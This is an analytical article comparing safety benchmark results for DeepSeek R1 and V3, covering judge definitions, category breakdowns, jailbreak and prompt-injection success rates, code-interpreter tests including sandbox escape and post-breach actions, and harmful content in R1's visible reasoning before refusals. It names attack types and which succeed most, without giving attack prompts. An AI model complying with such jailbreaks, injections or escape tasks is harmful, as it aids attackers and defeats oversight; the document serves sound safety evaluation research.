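Different definitions of an unsafe response are probably one of the main reasons the two tests rank the models differently. AIR-Bench counts a response as unsafe if it contains any information that helps with the request, and V3's unsafe rate there was 61.2%. DeepSeek's in-house test accepts a relevant answer that acknowledges the risk and gives suitable warnings, and V3's unsafe rate there was 17.6%. Suppose V3 often answers a risky question and adds a warning, while R1 more often either refuses or helps without reservation. V3 would then do better than R1 under DeepSeek's definition but worse under AIR-Bench's. Scoring one set of responses under both definitions would show whether this happens. DeepSeek's figures give little support to this explanation, because R1 refused less often than V3 on the in-house test.

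Refusals have no common definition either. On the Chinese benchmark, the China Unicom team counted 67.6% of R1's responses as refusals and rated 67.2% as responsible. On DeepSeek's in-house test, half of which is also in Chinese, R1's refusal rate was 5.6%. Many of the refusals that the China Unicom team counted were probably careful replies of the kind DeepSeek labels as safe. R1's higher refusal rate on one test and lower rate on the other may therefore not be a contradiction.

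GPT-4o was the judge for both AIR-Bench and DeepSeek's in-house test, but the two tests rank the models in opposite orders. In this case, the judge's instructions seem to matter more than which model is the judge.

The language of the requests affects the size of the gap between R1 and V3, but it can't explain which model comes out safer. R1 compares worst with V3 on CNSafe and best on AIR-Bench, and both results come from requests in English. In Chinese, R1's unsafe rate on CNSafe is 13 points higher than V3's, while both models produce almost no harmful output on CHiSafetyBench, even though the two benchmarks follow the same standard.

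Testing a model through a company's service can also give a different result from testing the weights alone. On HarmBench, DeepSeek's filter raised R1's safety rate from 35.0% to 89.3%, so a researcher who unknowingly tested R1 with the filter on would have found it fairly safe. This probably did not happen with AIR-Bench, because R1 and V3 both gave harmful responses to roughly half of the prompts or more.

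The mix of prompts may matter most. Suppose R1 gives harmful answers to 20% of requests for hateful text and 60% of requests for help with hacking, while V3 does so for 40% and 30%. (These numbers are invented.) If four-fifths of a test's prompts ask for hateful text and the rest ask about hacking, R1's unsafe rate is 28% and V3's is 38%. If the proportions are reversed, R1's rate is 52% and V3's is 32%. R1 therefore looks safer on the first test and V3 on the second, even though neither model's behavior has changed. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* reports a similar pattern, with R1 much safer than V3 on AIR-Bench but less safe on tests of cyberattacks and malicious code.

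## Which kinds of harm account for the difference

R1's extra harmful answers to direct requests are mostly about crime. Three studies found that R1 helps with criminal requests more often than V3, and two found the same for requests for help that would hurt particular people or businesses. The studies disagree about discrimination. The most alarming figure is for requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where the rate of harmful answers rose from 3.6% for V3 to 46.4% for R1, but it comes from one test with only 28 such requests.

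Turning the published percentages back into numbers of responses shows where each overall gap comes from.

### DeepSeek's 85 extra unsafe responses

DeepSeek's in-house test has 40 questions in each of its 28 subcategories, so the number under each of the four headings must be a multiple of 40. *DeepSeek-R1* gives only percentages for the headings, but groups of 440, 200, 160 and 320 questions reproduce them all. The counts below are arithmetic on that basis, for both models without the external filter:

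| Heading | Questions | V3 unsafe | R1 unsafe | Extra for R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal acts | 440 | 76 (17.3%) | 127 (28.9%) | 51 |
| Harmful behaviour | 200 | 35 (17.5%) | 65 (32.5%) | 30 |
| Ethical issues | 160 | 21 (13.1%) | 27 (16.9%) | 6 |
| Discrimination | 320 | 65 (20.3%) | 63 (19.7%) | −2 |
| All | 1,120 | 197 (17.6%) | 282 (25.2%) | 85 |

Illegal acts include violence, terrorism, drugs, gambling and cybercrime. Harmful behaviour covers physical and psychological harm, invasion of privacy, and economic harm, such as the theft of trade secrets. These two categories make up 57% of the questions but account for 81 of the 85 extra unsafe responses.

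The gap is wider for harmful behaviour (15.0 percentage points) than for illegal acts (11.6), but illegal acts contribute more to the overall gap because DeepSeek wrote more than twice as many questions about them. The overall gap would have been larger if those proportions had been reversed.

The gaps for illegal acts and harmful behaviour are unlikely to be due to chance. They are about 4.1 and 3.5 standard errors wide, or about 2.9 and 2.5 if each question and its translation are counted as one question. The gap for ethical issues is less than one standard error, so it could easily be noise, and the two models are practically tied on discrimination.

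R1 also changed differently under the two main headings. On illegal acts, it refused 38 questions, compared with 61 for V3, so 23 of its 51 extra unsafe responses correspond to a drop in refusals. On harmful behaviour, where the request was to hurt or exploit someone, R1 refused only 7 fewer questions than V3. The other 23 of its 30 extra unsafe responses correspond to a drop in safe answers, so R1's main problem there was that it engaged with the question and handled the risk badly.

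DeepSeek describes the results for each category of harm rather differently, saying that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on illegal acts and ethical issues but only about average on discrimination and harmful behaviour. This doesn't fit the figures for R1 alone, which has the highest unsafe rate on illegal acts of the six models compared. GPT-4o is second at 22.5%, and OpenAI's o1 is lowest at 12.3%.

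The description does fit R1 with the filter on. Its unsafe rate on illegal acts falls to 6.6%, well below o1's. The filter removed about three-quarters of R1's unsafe responses on illegal acts but only a little over half on discrimination. This makes sense for a filter that starts from a list of keywords, because a question about drugs or weapons is likely to contain one, while a prejudiced question may use only ordinary words. People who run the downloaded weights don't have the filter, so they lose the most protection on illegal acts.

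Even with the filter on, R1 gave 36 more unsafe responses than V3, and 27 of them were about illegal acts or harmful behaviour.

### Weapons, drugs and other crimes

DeepSeek's results stop at the four headings, so they don't show which crimes R1 helped with. The HarmBench results in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* are more specific. Marjanović's team reported percentages for six categories, and the group sizes in this table are the ones that fit those percentages and add up to the 200 requests in the test:

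| Category | Requests | V3 harmful | R1 harmful | Extra for R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 28 | 1 (3.6%) | 13 (46.4%) | 12 |
| Illegal activity | 58 | 2 (3.4%) | 7 (12.1%) | 5 |
| Cybercrime | 40 | 14 (35.0%) | 17 (42.5%) | 3 |
| Misinformation | 34 | 17 (50.0%) | 20 (58.8%) | 3 |
| General harm | 21 | 1 (4.8%) | 2 (9.5%) | 1 |
| Harassment | 19 | 1 (5.3%) | 1 (5.3%) | 0 |

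R1 gave 24 more harmful responses than V3, and half of that gap comes from one category with 14% of the requests. On the other 172 requests, R1 gave 47 harmful responses and V3 gave 35. This gap of 7 percentage points is about 1.5 standard errors if the two sets of responses are treated as unrelated, which is too small to rule out chance.

R1 gave harmful responses most often to requests for misinformation, where the paper calls it "most vulnerable". But V3 gave harmful responses to half of the same requests, so the two models mostly share this weakness. Misinformation accounts for only 3 of R1's 24 extra harmful responses.

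The chemical and biological result stands out because R1 answered almost half of these requests harmfully, while V3 and other chat models handled nearly all of them safely. V3 gave one harmful response out of 28, as did Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the safest model in the test, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave two.

With only 28 requests, the size of the effect is very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for R1's rate runs from about 30% to 64%. The difference from V3 is harder to dismiss as chance. V3 failed once, so R1 must have failed on at least 12 requests that V3 handled safely, while V3 can have failed on at most one that R1 handled safely. If each disagreement were equally likely to favor either model, a split as uneven as 13 to 1 would happen about twice in 1,000 tries. Looking for a striking result in any of six categories raises that probability to about one in 100.

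Llama Guard labelled all the responses and may also have mislabelled some. A handful of wrong labels would change this category's rate a good deal. Marjanović's team released the models' outputs along with its code, so other researchers could check the labels on R1's 13 flagged responses. The category combines weapons with drugs, and the published rates don't separate them, so the 46.4% doesn't measure how often R1 helps with weapons.

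No other study has clearly reproduced this result. Jiang and colleagues wrote 500 requests for each of six scientific fields, and their chemistry requests dealt with explosives. Across all six fields, R1's rate was only about five points higher than V3-0324's. But V3-0324 broke the usage policy in about 80% of its responses, so R1's overall rate could have been at most about 20 points higher, not 43. Later versions showed no such gap in *FlagEval Findings Report*, where R1-0528 had a rate of 40% and V3-0324 a rate of 45% on 20 requests of this kind.

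The broader finding about crime has better support. DeepSeek's heading of illegal acts covers terrorism, drugs and cybercrime, which HarmBench spreads over its first three categories. V3 gave harmful responses to 17 of the 126 requests in those categories (13.5%) and R1 to 37 (29.4%). In DeepSeek's test, the rates were 17.3% and 28.9%. These results are close, even though the two teams wrote or chose their questions separately and used different judges. It would be reasonable to expect R1 to give harmful responses to requests for criminal help about twice as often as V3, somewhat less or slightly more depending on the test.

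### Cyberattacks and malicious code

The gap on HarmBench's cybercrime prompts is small, with 14 harmful responses from V3 and 17 from R1. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* tested this area with far more prompts, all from CyberSecEval, a public collection of security tests. The paper reports safety rates, so a higher number means a safer model.

The first test used 377 requests, one for each attack technique that the researchers took from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods hackers use. V3's safety rate was 14.6% and R1's was 7.4%. The gap is about three standard errors, so it is probably real, but V3 was hardly safe on this test either. OpenAI's o3-mini had a safety rate of 80.9%.

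The second test produced a much larger gap. It gave the models 500 tasks in which they were to write or run code with a code interpreter, a tool that lets a model execute programs. V3's safety rate was 82.2% and R1's was 49.6%. The results by category imply 100 tasks in each, so the percentages of malicious responses are also counts:

| Type of task | V3 malicious | R1 malicious | Extra for R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
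| Actions after a break-in | 10 | 70 | 60 |
| Social engineering (deceiving people) | 6 | 59 | 53 |
| Attacking other machines from the interpreter | 1 | 33 | 32 |
| Gaining extra privileges on a machine | 26 | 54 | 28 |
| Escaping from an isolated environment | 46 | 36 | −10 |

R1 did worse than V3 in four of the five categories, and two of those four account for 113 of its 163 extra malicious responses. It did better at declining to escape from an isolated environment, although that difference of ten responses could be due to chance.

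The same researchers found R1 safer than V3 on AIR-Bench. They used GPT-4o as the judge and applied the same strict rule for AIR-Bench and both of these security tests, so a stricter judge or definition can't explain why R1 is safer than V3 on AIR-Bench but less safe on the security tests. The difference must come from the prompts, and the researchers point to the more complex tasks and settings in the security tests.

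In a third test, the models had to try to trick a simulated victim into giving away information or running malware, in 200 conversations. Both V3 and R1 attempted the deception every time, so both had a safety rate of zero, but R1 was better at it and would therefore be more dangerous in a fraudster's hands. Llama 3.3 graded the attempts out of five, giving R1 an average of 2.89 and V3 2.17, with the widest difference in persuasion (3.78 compared with 2.58).

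R1 did worse than V3 on cybercrime in two independent studies. The gap ranged from about 7 points when the models answered requests about attack techniques to 33 points when they had to produce working code. R1's training in programming might have made it more willing to complete a coding task whatever its purpose, but none of these tests can show that.

### Harm to people and businesses

CNSafe doesn't have a general category for crime. Two of its four scored categories, though, overlap with what DeepSeek calls harmful behaviour. Commercial misconduct includes unfair competition and the theft of trade secrets, and rights infringement includes damage to people's health, reputation and privacy. Ying's team found these unsafe rates:

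| Category | V3, Chinese | R1, Chinese | Gap | V3, English | R1, English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial misconduct | 12.4% | 28.0% | 15.6 | 11.2% | 69.0% | 57.8 |
| Rights infringement | 6.1% | 19.7% | 13.6 | 9.4% | 66.1% | 56.7 |
| Discrimination | 14.1% | 27.3% | 13.2 | 21.1% | 54.3% | 33.2 |
| Violation of "core socialist values" | 4.5% | 14.8% | 10.3 | 9.9% | 59.5% | 49.6 |

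In both languages, the gaps are largest for commercial misconduct and rights infringement. In Chinese they are 15.6 and 13.6 points, close to the 15.0-point gap that DeepSeek found for harmful behaviour using different questions. The English gaps are almost four times as large. In the other studies, only two kinds of code-interpreter task, actions after a break-in and social engineering, show gaps of that size.

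The HarmBench results support this pattern less strongly. V3 and R1 each gave one harmful response to the 19 requests about harassment, and R1 gave only one more than V3 on general harm. In an example that Marjanović's team published, R1 declined a request to encourage bullying and recommended seeking support. R1's weakness may therefore lie more in helping users exploit someone in practical ways, such as by invading their privacy, than in open cruelty. The numbers in these HarmBench categories are too small to be confident of this.

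The gap on CNSafe is also more evenly spread than the gaps in the other tests. R1 is at least 10 points worse than V3 in every category and both languages, and no single category accounts for most of the difference. R1 may be weaker than V3 in everything this test covers, or something about the prompts or the labelling may have raised R1's rates in every category.

### Political content and discrimination

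The category on "core socialist values" partly measures conformity with Chinese political rules, and the paper's table doesn't separate the political topics from terrorism and violence. Leaving out the whole category barely changes R1's average gap with V3, which goes from 13.2 to 14.1 points in Chinese and from 49.3 to 49.2 in English. The evidence that R1 did worse on CNSafe therefore doesn't depend on accepting the Chinese government's definition of harmful speech.

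R1 was more cautious than V3 on political questions in another Chinese test. The rates published in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* imply that R1 refused 250 of 266 risky questions about "violation of values", while V3 refused 230. The difference is about 2.9 standard errors. So reasoning did not make R1 generally less likely to follow Chinese political rules.

Discrimination shows the least consistent pattern of all:

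- In DeepSeek's in-house test, V3 and R1 gave 65 and 63 unsafe responses to 320 questions.
- On BBQ, the public benchmark for social bias, the two models had almost the same score.
- The China Unicom team found that R1 refused 63 of 197 risky questions about discrimination and V3 refused 47, which slightly favours R1.
- On CNSafe, R1's unsafe rate was 13 points higher than V3's in Chinese and 33 points higher in English.

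The CNSafe results are the exception, but even there discrimination has the smallest English gap of the four categories. V3 has its highest unsafe rate on discrimination in both languages, and discrimination is also its worst category in DeepSeek's test. R1 may add so little harm here partly because V3 was already weak. A test made up mostly of questions about prejudice would tend to show a smaller difference between the two models than one mostly about crime.

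### Whether copyright explains the HarmBench gap

In DeepSeek's own HarmBench test, the gap between R1 and V3 without the filter was 32 points, compared with 12 in the test by Marjanović's team. DeepSeek attributes R1's low score to requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics. If those requests fully explained the score, it would matter much less to anyone worried about weapons or hacking.

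DeepSeek gives this as the reason R1 trails other models in general, not V3 in particular, and it doesn't report HarmBench scores by category. Copyright alone could produce a 32-point gap only if at least 32% of the requests concerned copyright. If exactly 32% did, R1 would have to fail every one of them and V3 none.

A better check is to remove copyright from the test, which Marjanović's team in effect did by using only categories unrelated to it. R1 still gave 24 more harmful responses than V3, so copyright can't explain why there is a gap at all, though it may help explain why DeepSeek's gap is so much larger than 12 points. Including R1's reasoning in the scoring may also account for some of the extra points, since DeepSeek's gap shrinks considerably when the reasoning is left out.

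The other tests also suggest that R1's extra unsafe responses are not only about intellectual property. In DeepSeek's in-house test, intellectual property is one of several topics under harmful behaviour, but most of R1's extra unsafe responses are about illegal acts. CNSafe puts intellectual property under commercial misconduct, but the gap between R1 and V3 is almost as large for rights infringement, a category unrelated to copyright. DeepSeek's claim that R1 "consistently shows strong safety measures" in other areas, including violence and privacy, is hard to reconcile with its in-house results, where R1 had the highest unsafe rates of the six models on both illegal acts and harmful behaviour.

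## Whether jailbreak attempts widen the difference or reverse it

V3 does better than R1 in most tests of direct requests, but with jailbreaks the studies contradict each other. DeepSeek found that jailbreaks left R1 far less safe than V3. Two other teams found that R1 resisted them better than V3, though neither model resisted them well. The table shows the attack success rate in the four main tests:

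| Test | Size | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's in-house questions with jailbreak templates | 2,232 templates | 36.4% | 85.9% |
| HarmBench requests with jailbreaks | Probably 200 requests | 66.0% | 72.5% |
| WildGuard | 810 prompts | 84.6% | 73.9% |
| CNSafe_RT | 1,000 prompts | Mostly 95–100% | Mostly 80–95% |

Across the tests, jailbreak success rates ranged from about 70% to 95% on R1 and from 36% to nearly 100% on V3. The R1 results are roughly consistent, so the conflict between studies is mainly about V3.

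### Tests in which R1 did worse

Jailbreak attempts widened the gap between V3's and R1's unsafe rates from 7.6 percentage points to 49.5. V3's rate rose from 17.6% to 36.4%, and R1's from 25.2% to 85.9%. DeepSeek attached its jailbreak templates at random to questions from its in-house test. GPT-4o labelled the responses, as it had for the direct questions, but with revised instructions to look for manipulation. DeepSeek doesn't report how many prompts it used, but even with only 100, the 49.5-point gap would be about eight standard errors wide, so chance can't explain it.

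When DeepSeek added jailbreaks to the prompts, safe answers fell from 74.3% to 54.7% of V3's responses and from 69.2% to 12.2% of R1's. R1 was the only one of the six models that refused less often with jailbreaks (1.9% of prompts, down from 5.6%). OpenAI's o1, the other reasoning model in the test, refused more often. It rejected 79.8% of the jailbreak prompts and gave unsafe responses to 12.1%, although OpenAI's own filters may have helped.

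DeepSeek says open models are more exposed to jailbreaks because people who run them locally have no external filter. With DeepSeek's filter on, both V3 and R1 had unsafe rates below 5%. But the lack of a filter can't be the whole reason for R1's unsafe rate of 85.9% without it, because Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B is also an open model and its rate was 29.7%, slightly lower than GPT-4o's 30.4%.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* also found R1 less safe than V3 under jailbreak attacks, which Marjanović's team generated with R1. The attacks raised V3's rate of harmful responses from 18.0% to 66.0% and R1's from 30.0% to 72.5%, so the gap narrowed from 12 points to 6.5. If the team used the same 200 requests as before, which is consistent with the percentages, the remaining gap is about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

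Only DeepSeek's test, then, shows jailbreaks making the difference between the models larger.

### Tests in which R1 did better

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* tested models on 810 prompts from WildGuard, a public dataset for testing safety tools. The attack success rate was 84.6% for V3 and 73.9% for R1, the lowest of the four open models. The gap between V3 and R1 is more than five standard errors. OpenAI's o3-mini had a lower rate than all four, but it was still 56.6%.

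The Llama model distilled from R1 also did better than Llama 3.3 on these jailbreaks, with a rate of 74.6% compared with 82.1%, although it had been less safe on direct requests. Both reasoning models therefore did better than their chat counterparts, which suggests that R1's lead over V3 here is not specific to that pair.

The team found cases in which a reasoning model noticed the danger while reasoning and then gave a fairly safe response. In other cases, R1 noticed the danger and helped anyway, took the disguised request at face value, or never considered safety. These are examples without counts, so they show that reasoning can help a model resist a jailbreak, but not how often it does.

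*Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* reports the clearest reversal. Ying's team turned questions from CNSafe into 1,000 jailbreak prompts, called CNSafe_RT, covering ten kinds of risk. V3's attack success rate was 95–100% in many categories and reached 100% for ethnic hatred and false information in both Chinese and English. R1's rates were typically 80–90% in Chinese and 85–95% in English.

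R1 was less safe than V3 on CNSafe's direct requests in both languages. The jailbreak prompts came from the same questions, so a difference in topics is unlikely to explain the reversal.

People also checked every response from both models on CNSafe_RT, so an unreliable judge model is unlikely to explain V3's very high rates. The results appear in a chart without exact figures, so how much lower R1's rates are is uncertain. If the overall rates were about 97% for V3 and 87% for R1, the gap on 1,000 prompts would be more than eight standard errors.

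Ying's team nevertheless concludes that visible reasoning increases risk under jailbreaks too, because R1 and QwQ-32B had much higher rates than the chat models in general. V3, the chat model most closely related to R1, is an exception. Unlike V3, Tencent's chat model Hunyuan resisted nearly all of these prompts, with an average rate of only 1.9%.

*FlagEval Findings Report* found that V3-0324 was easier to jailbreak than R1-0528. These later versions of the two models rank in the same order as the earlier ones did on WildGuard and CNSafe_RT.

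### A mismatch in the WildGuard figures

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* gives two inconsistent figures for R1 on WildGuard. The attack success rate of 73.9% implies that 26.1% of responses were safe, but a separate comparison of R1's reasoning with its answers gives a safety rate of 33.2% for the answers. The two safety rates for the distilled Llama are closer, at 25.4% and 28.7%. On the other three benchmarks in that comparison, the rates for answers match those in the rest of the paper.

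The reported attack success rate is too low to fit the explanation that the judge read R1's reasoning as well as its answers. R1's reasoning traces were safe only 18.9% of the time, so a judge that flagged a response whenever either part was harmful would have given R1 a rate of at least 81.1%.

The mix of prompts is a more likely reason. According to the paper's appendix, the WildGuard set contains both harmless and harmful prompts, while the comparison of reasoning and answers is labelled as covering unsafe prompts. If the attack success rate counted every prompt that R1 complied with, including harmless ones, it would be higher than the rate for harmful prompts alone. R1's two figures are compatible with this if no more than about 79% of the prompts were harmful. The team may also have given the judge different instructions for the two scores, and the paper doesn't establish which explanation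 is correct.

R1 would probably still lead V3 on WildGuard if the first explanation were correct, though the size of its lead is less certain. Even if V3 complied with every harmless prompt, the assumption most favourable to it, it would have done worse than R1 on the harmful prompts if they made up at least 47% of the set.

### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is an instruction planted in a model's input to make it depart from its task. The instruction may be harmless in itself, so testing for it mainly measures whether an outsider can redirect the model, rather than whether the model will help with something dangerous. In the same team's test of 251 cases from CyberSecEval, the attack worked on V3 in 86 cases (34.3%) and on R1 in 101 (40.2%).

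The gap of 6 points is only about 1.4 standard errors wide, so it is weak evidence that R1 is worse. All of it comes from direct injection, where the planted instruction is in the user's own message. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Type of injection | Cases | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 196 | 52 | 68 |
| Indirect (planted in other material) | 55 | 34 | 33 |

R1's rate on direct injection is only about 1.3 times V3's. The paper describes the reasoning models' rates as nearly double those of the others, which is true of the distilled Llama compared with Llama 3.3 (33.7% and 15.8%). Indirect injection is more worrying for a model that reads web pages or emails on someone's behalf, and R1 and V3 are equally weak against it.

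### Ceilings, judges and reasoning traces

V3's rates on CNSafe_RT are so close to 100% that they had little room to rise, which can hide part of a difference between two models. But this can't explain why R1 scored lower, because a model easier to jailbreak than V3 should also have scored close to 100%.

The judge model doesn't explain the conflict either, since GPT-4o judged the responses both in DeepSeek's test and on WildGuard. As with direct requests, defining a safe answer more strictly than DeepSeek does might raise V3's rate, but the papers don't score the same jailbreak responses under both definitions.

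If the two models were equally safe, GPT-4o would have had to mislabel about half of one model's responses, or about a quarter of each model's in opposite directions, to produce DeepSeek's 49.5-point gap. However, DeepSeek does not report how closely GPT-4o's labels matched people's under the revised instructions.

If DeepSeek's judge read the reasoning traces in this test, that could account for some of the gap. On WildGuard, scoring R1's traces instead of its answers raised the share marked as harmful from 66.8% to 81.1%, which would remove most of R1's lead over V3 there.

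The effect would have to be much larger to explain DeepSeek's result, with R1 giving a safe answer after a harmful trace on about half of all prompts. On WildGuard, only a third of R1's answers were safe at all, so the traces may explain some of DeepSeek's gap, but probably not all of it.

### The type of attack

The best-supported explanation is that R1 and V3 are vulnerable to different attacks, so the result depends on which attacks a test contains. In *Weakest Link in the Chain*, Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025) compared reasoning models with chat models in the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families. They used garak, an automated security testing tool, to run 35 attack probes (sets of test prompts) in seven categories. They counted an attack as successful only if the model complied fully.

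In the DeepSeek pair, R1 had an attack success rate of 34.9%, compared with 39.1% for V3. The reasoning model also had a lower rate in the Llama pair (53.5% compared with 58.6%), and the Qwen models were almost level. The average rate was 42.5% for the reasoning models and 45.5% for the chat models.

The paper gives V3's release date as December 2024 but links to the download page for V3-0324, so its V3 figures may belong to that later version.

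Within the DeepSeek pair, the results differ enormously from one category to another:

| Category | Probes | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, an automated jailbreak generator | 1 | 3.7% | 81.5% |
| Adversarial suffixes | 1 | 0.0% | 47.4% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 52.0% | 52.6% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 17 | 26.0% | 26.2% |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 59.2% | 55.2% |
| Malware generation | 4 | 89.5% | 64.2% |
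| Malicious web scripts | 4 | 37.2% | 0.0% |

With the same models, tool and standard for success, R1 is 78 points worse than V3 in one category and 37 points better in another. A test made up mostly of attacks like those in the first two rows would support DeepSeek's claim that jailbreaks make R1 much less safe than V3, while one weighted towards the last two would suggest that R1 is safer.

The overall averages depend on this weighting too. Krishna and colleagues note that R1 probably ranks ahead of V3 because its two worst categories contain only one probe each, while role-play has 17. If each category counted equally, R1's average would be 46.7% and V3's 38.2%, reversing the ranking. The choice between the two averages is somewhat arbitrary, and an attacker who can keep trying different methods cares more about the most effective ones than about any average.

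The two largest differences in V3's favour also rest on few prompts. The percentages for TAP are consistent with 27 attempts on each model, with one success against V3 and 22 against R1. Since the team ran each prompt three times, there were probably nine separate prompts. A difference of 21 successes is still hard to explain by chance, but nine prompts are too few to measure its size reliably.

Some of these categories aren't really jailbreaks. The malware probes, for example, are plain requests for malicious code. R1 did better than V3 on them, but it complied far more often than V3 in the code-interpreter tests in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*. The form of the task seems to matter a great deal, even within one subject.

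None of this explains why V3 did so much better in DeepSeek's test than in the others. DeepSeek may have trained V3 to resist templates like the ones in its test, many of which could have been circulating for some time. This is conjecture, and two results count against it. When DeepSeek added the templates, V3's refusal rate barely rose, from 8.1% to 8.9%, while GPT-4o's rose from 17.1% to 57.3%. A model that had learned to recognise the templates might be expected to refuse more often, although it could also have learned to give safe answers. V3 also did no better than R1 on the role-play probes, which come from jailbreaks that users had shared publicly.

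Another possible explanation for the suffix attack results, which Krishna and colleagues suggest but didn't test, is that reasoning models try to make sense of everything in a prompt while chat models ignore the parts that look strange. If this also applied to DeepSeek's randomly combined prompts, V3 might have resisted some of the jailbreaks because it didn't understand them. But V3 gave safe answers to more than half of those prompts, and DeepSeek counts only relevant answers as safe. V3 therefore seems to have understood most of what it was asked, and its low rate of unsafe answers in that test still has no good explanation.

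## Whether the harm lies in the visible reasoning or in the answer

Because R1 shows its reasoning as well as its answer, a judge that reads all of its output has two texts to check for harm, compared with one for V3. This can make R1 look worse even where its answers are as safe as V3's.

Suppose each model responds to 100 harmful requests and gives 20 harmful answers. On another 15 requests, R1 works out harmful details in its reasoning and then refuses. (These numbers are invented.) If the judge reads only the answers, both models have an unsafe rate of 20%. If it reads everything, R1's rate is 35% and V3's is still 20%. When a judge marks a response as unsafe if either part is harmful, the unsafe rate is:

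$$P(\text{unsafe}) = P(\text{harmful answer}) + P(\text{harmful trace, safe answer})$$

The last term is always zero for V3, since it has no trace.

Safety tests of R1 can reasonably count harm in the reasoning trace, because anyone who runs the downloaded weights can read the trace, and DeepSeek's own safety reward covered it as well as the answer. But harmful traces and harmful answers need different remedies. A company can hide the traces on its own service, but harmful answers would still reach users.

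### DeepSeek's HarmBench scores

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek reports R1's safety rate on HarmBench both with the reasoning and without it:

| | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 67.0% | 96.0% |
| R1, reasoning hidden | 58.0% | 96.3% |
| R1, reasoning shown | 35.0% | 89.3% |

Without the filter, R1's safety rate was 32 percentage points lower than V3's when its visible reasoning was judged along with its answer. The gap was 9 points when only the answer was judged, so the reasoning accounted for the other 23. Of R1's answers, 58% were safe, but about two in five of those followed reasoning that the judge considered harmful.

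DeepSeek's HarmBench scores are all consistent with a set of 300 requests. If the set was that size, the 9-point gap between the answers is about 2.3 standard errors. R1's answers were probably less safe than V3's on this test, but the difference was much smaller than the 32-point gap. DeepSeek attributes R1's low score to requests for copyrighted text. These requests may add to the effect of the reasoning trace if R1 includes a song's lyrics in its reasoning but not in its answer.

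With the filter on, R1's answers are as safe as V3's, and R1 is less safe only when its reasoning trace is also evaluated. One possible reason is that the filter's review prompt has a slot for the model's answer but no separate slot for its reasoning. If V3 reviews only the answer, a harmful trace followed by a polite refusal would pass the filter.

Of the six public benchmarks in DeepSeek's comparison, HarmBench is the only one where showing the reasoning changes R1's score by more than about one point. The average across the other five is 96.0% without the reasoning and 96.1% with it. R1 scores slightly higher with its reasoning on XSTest and Do-Not-Answer. Differences this small may be due to chance, though a judge might also give R1 credit for discussing the risk.

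### How a safe answer can follow harmful reasoning

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* offers a second comparison. The researchers extracted R1's reasoning and had GPT-4o judge it with the same prompt as the final answers. The last column here is arithmetic on their safety rates:

| Test | Answer | Trace | Safe answers that followed a harmful trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 51.6% | 48.5% | At least 6% |
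| MITRE attack techniques | 7.4% | 4.8% | At least 35% |
| Code interpreter | 49.6% | 38.9% | At least 22% |
| WildGuard jailbreaks | 33.2% | 18.9% | At least 43% |

These are minimums because some harmful answers may have followed safe reasoning, which would hide part of the effect.

R1's visible reasoning was less safe than its answers on all four tests, and the distilled Llama model showed the same pattern. But harmful reasoning can't explain R1's poor results on the two security tests, because its answers alone were less safe than V3's.

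The researchers describe two ways in which a trace can be less safe than the answer. Sometimes R1 starts working on the harmful request and writes down useful methods, flagging the problem only at the end. In one example, a user asks how to break into an international organisation's network. R1 goes through several approaches before saying that this is illegal and refusing, so the trace still gives a reader some of the help they wanted.

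In other cases, R1's reasoning identifies the risk early and moves towards a safer response. When a user asked how to reword academic articles to get past plagiarism checkers, R1's reasoning covered honest ways to paraphrase, and R1 then gave advice on citing sources. The reasoning contained information related to the request but no way of cheating, which the researchers consider less serious.

The paper doesn't report how common each pattern is. This matters because its strict rule counts any information that helps with the request as unsafe, so some of the "unsafe" traces may just show R1 working out how to respond responsibly. The same uncertainty applies to the 23 points on HarmBench.

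Recognising a risk does not guarantee a safe answer. *FlagEval Findings Report* used a language model to analyse R1-0528's reasoning on harmful prompts. The analysing model found that R1-0528 was aware of the controversy every time, but labelled 31.9% of its responses as answers with details. It flagged risk in the reasoning only 6.7% of the time.

### Which text the main studies scored

The main results in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* for AIR-Bench and the two security tests are for R1's answers. In the three studies behind the view that R1 is less safe on direct requests, it is harder to tell what the judge read:

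- DeepSeek's in-house test labelled pairs of questions and answers. In its table of public benchmarks, DeepSeek uses the plain name "DeepSeek-R1" for the full output and adds "hide cot" (for chain of thought) when it leaves out the reasoning. The in-house results use the plain name, which hints that the judge saw the traces too.
- Marjanović's team describes Llama Guard as scoring "response harmfulness", which could mean the answer or the whole output.
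- Ying's team counts a response as unsafe if it contains text that poses a safety risk. That would include the trace if the judges saw it, but the paper doesn't specify which text they received.

It is possible to work out how much this could matter. Suppose R1's answers were exactly as safe as V3's, and the whole gap came from harmful traces before safe answers. If V3's unsafe rate is $v$ and R1's measured rate is $r$, the share of R1's safe answers that followed a harmful trace would have to be:

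$$s = \frac{r - v}{1 - v}$$

| Test | V3 unsafe rate | R1 unsafe rate | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's in-house test | 17.6% | 25.2% | 9% |
| HarmBench, Marjanović's team | 18.0% | 30.0% | 15% |
| CNSafe in Chinese | 9.3% | 22.5% | 15% |
| CNSafe in English | 12.9% | 62.2% | 57% |

In DeepSeek's own HarmBench test, the share was about 40%. So if the judges read the traces, harmful reasoning could explain the entire gap in the first three rows. It is less likely to explain the entire gap for CNSafe in English, where R1's answers were probably less safe too.

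Scoring the traces could also explain why R1 appeared to refuse less often than V3 on the in-house test. A refusal that follows a harmful trace would count as an unsafe response, which would lower the measured refusal rate.

None of this shows that the traces caused these gaps. The traces made almost no difference on most of the public benchmarks. But DeepSeek's in-house result is weaker evidence about R1's answers than its large sample suggests. The security tests are the best evidence that the answers themselves are less safe, and the 9-point gap on HarmBench adds some support.

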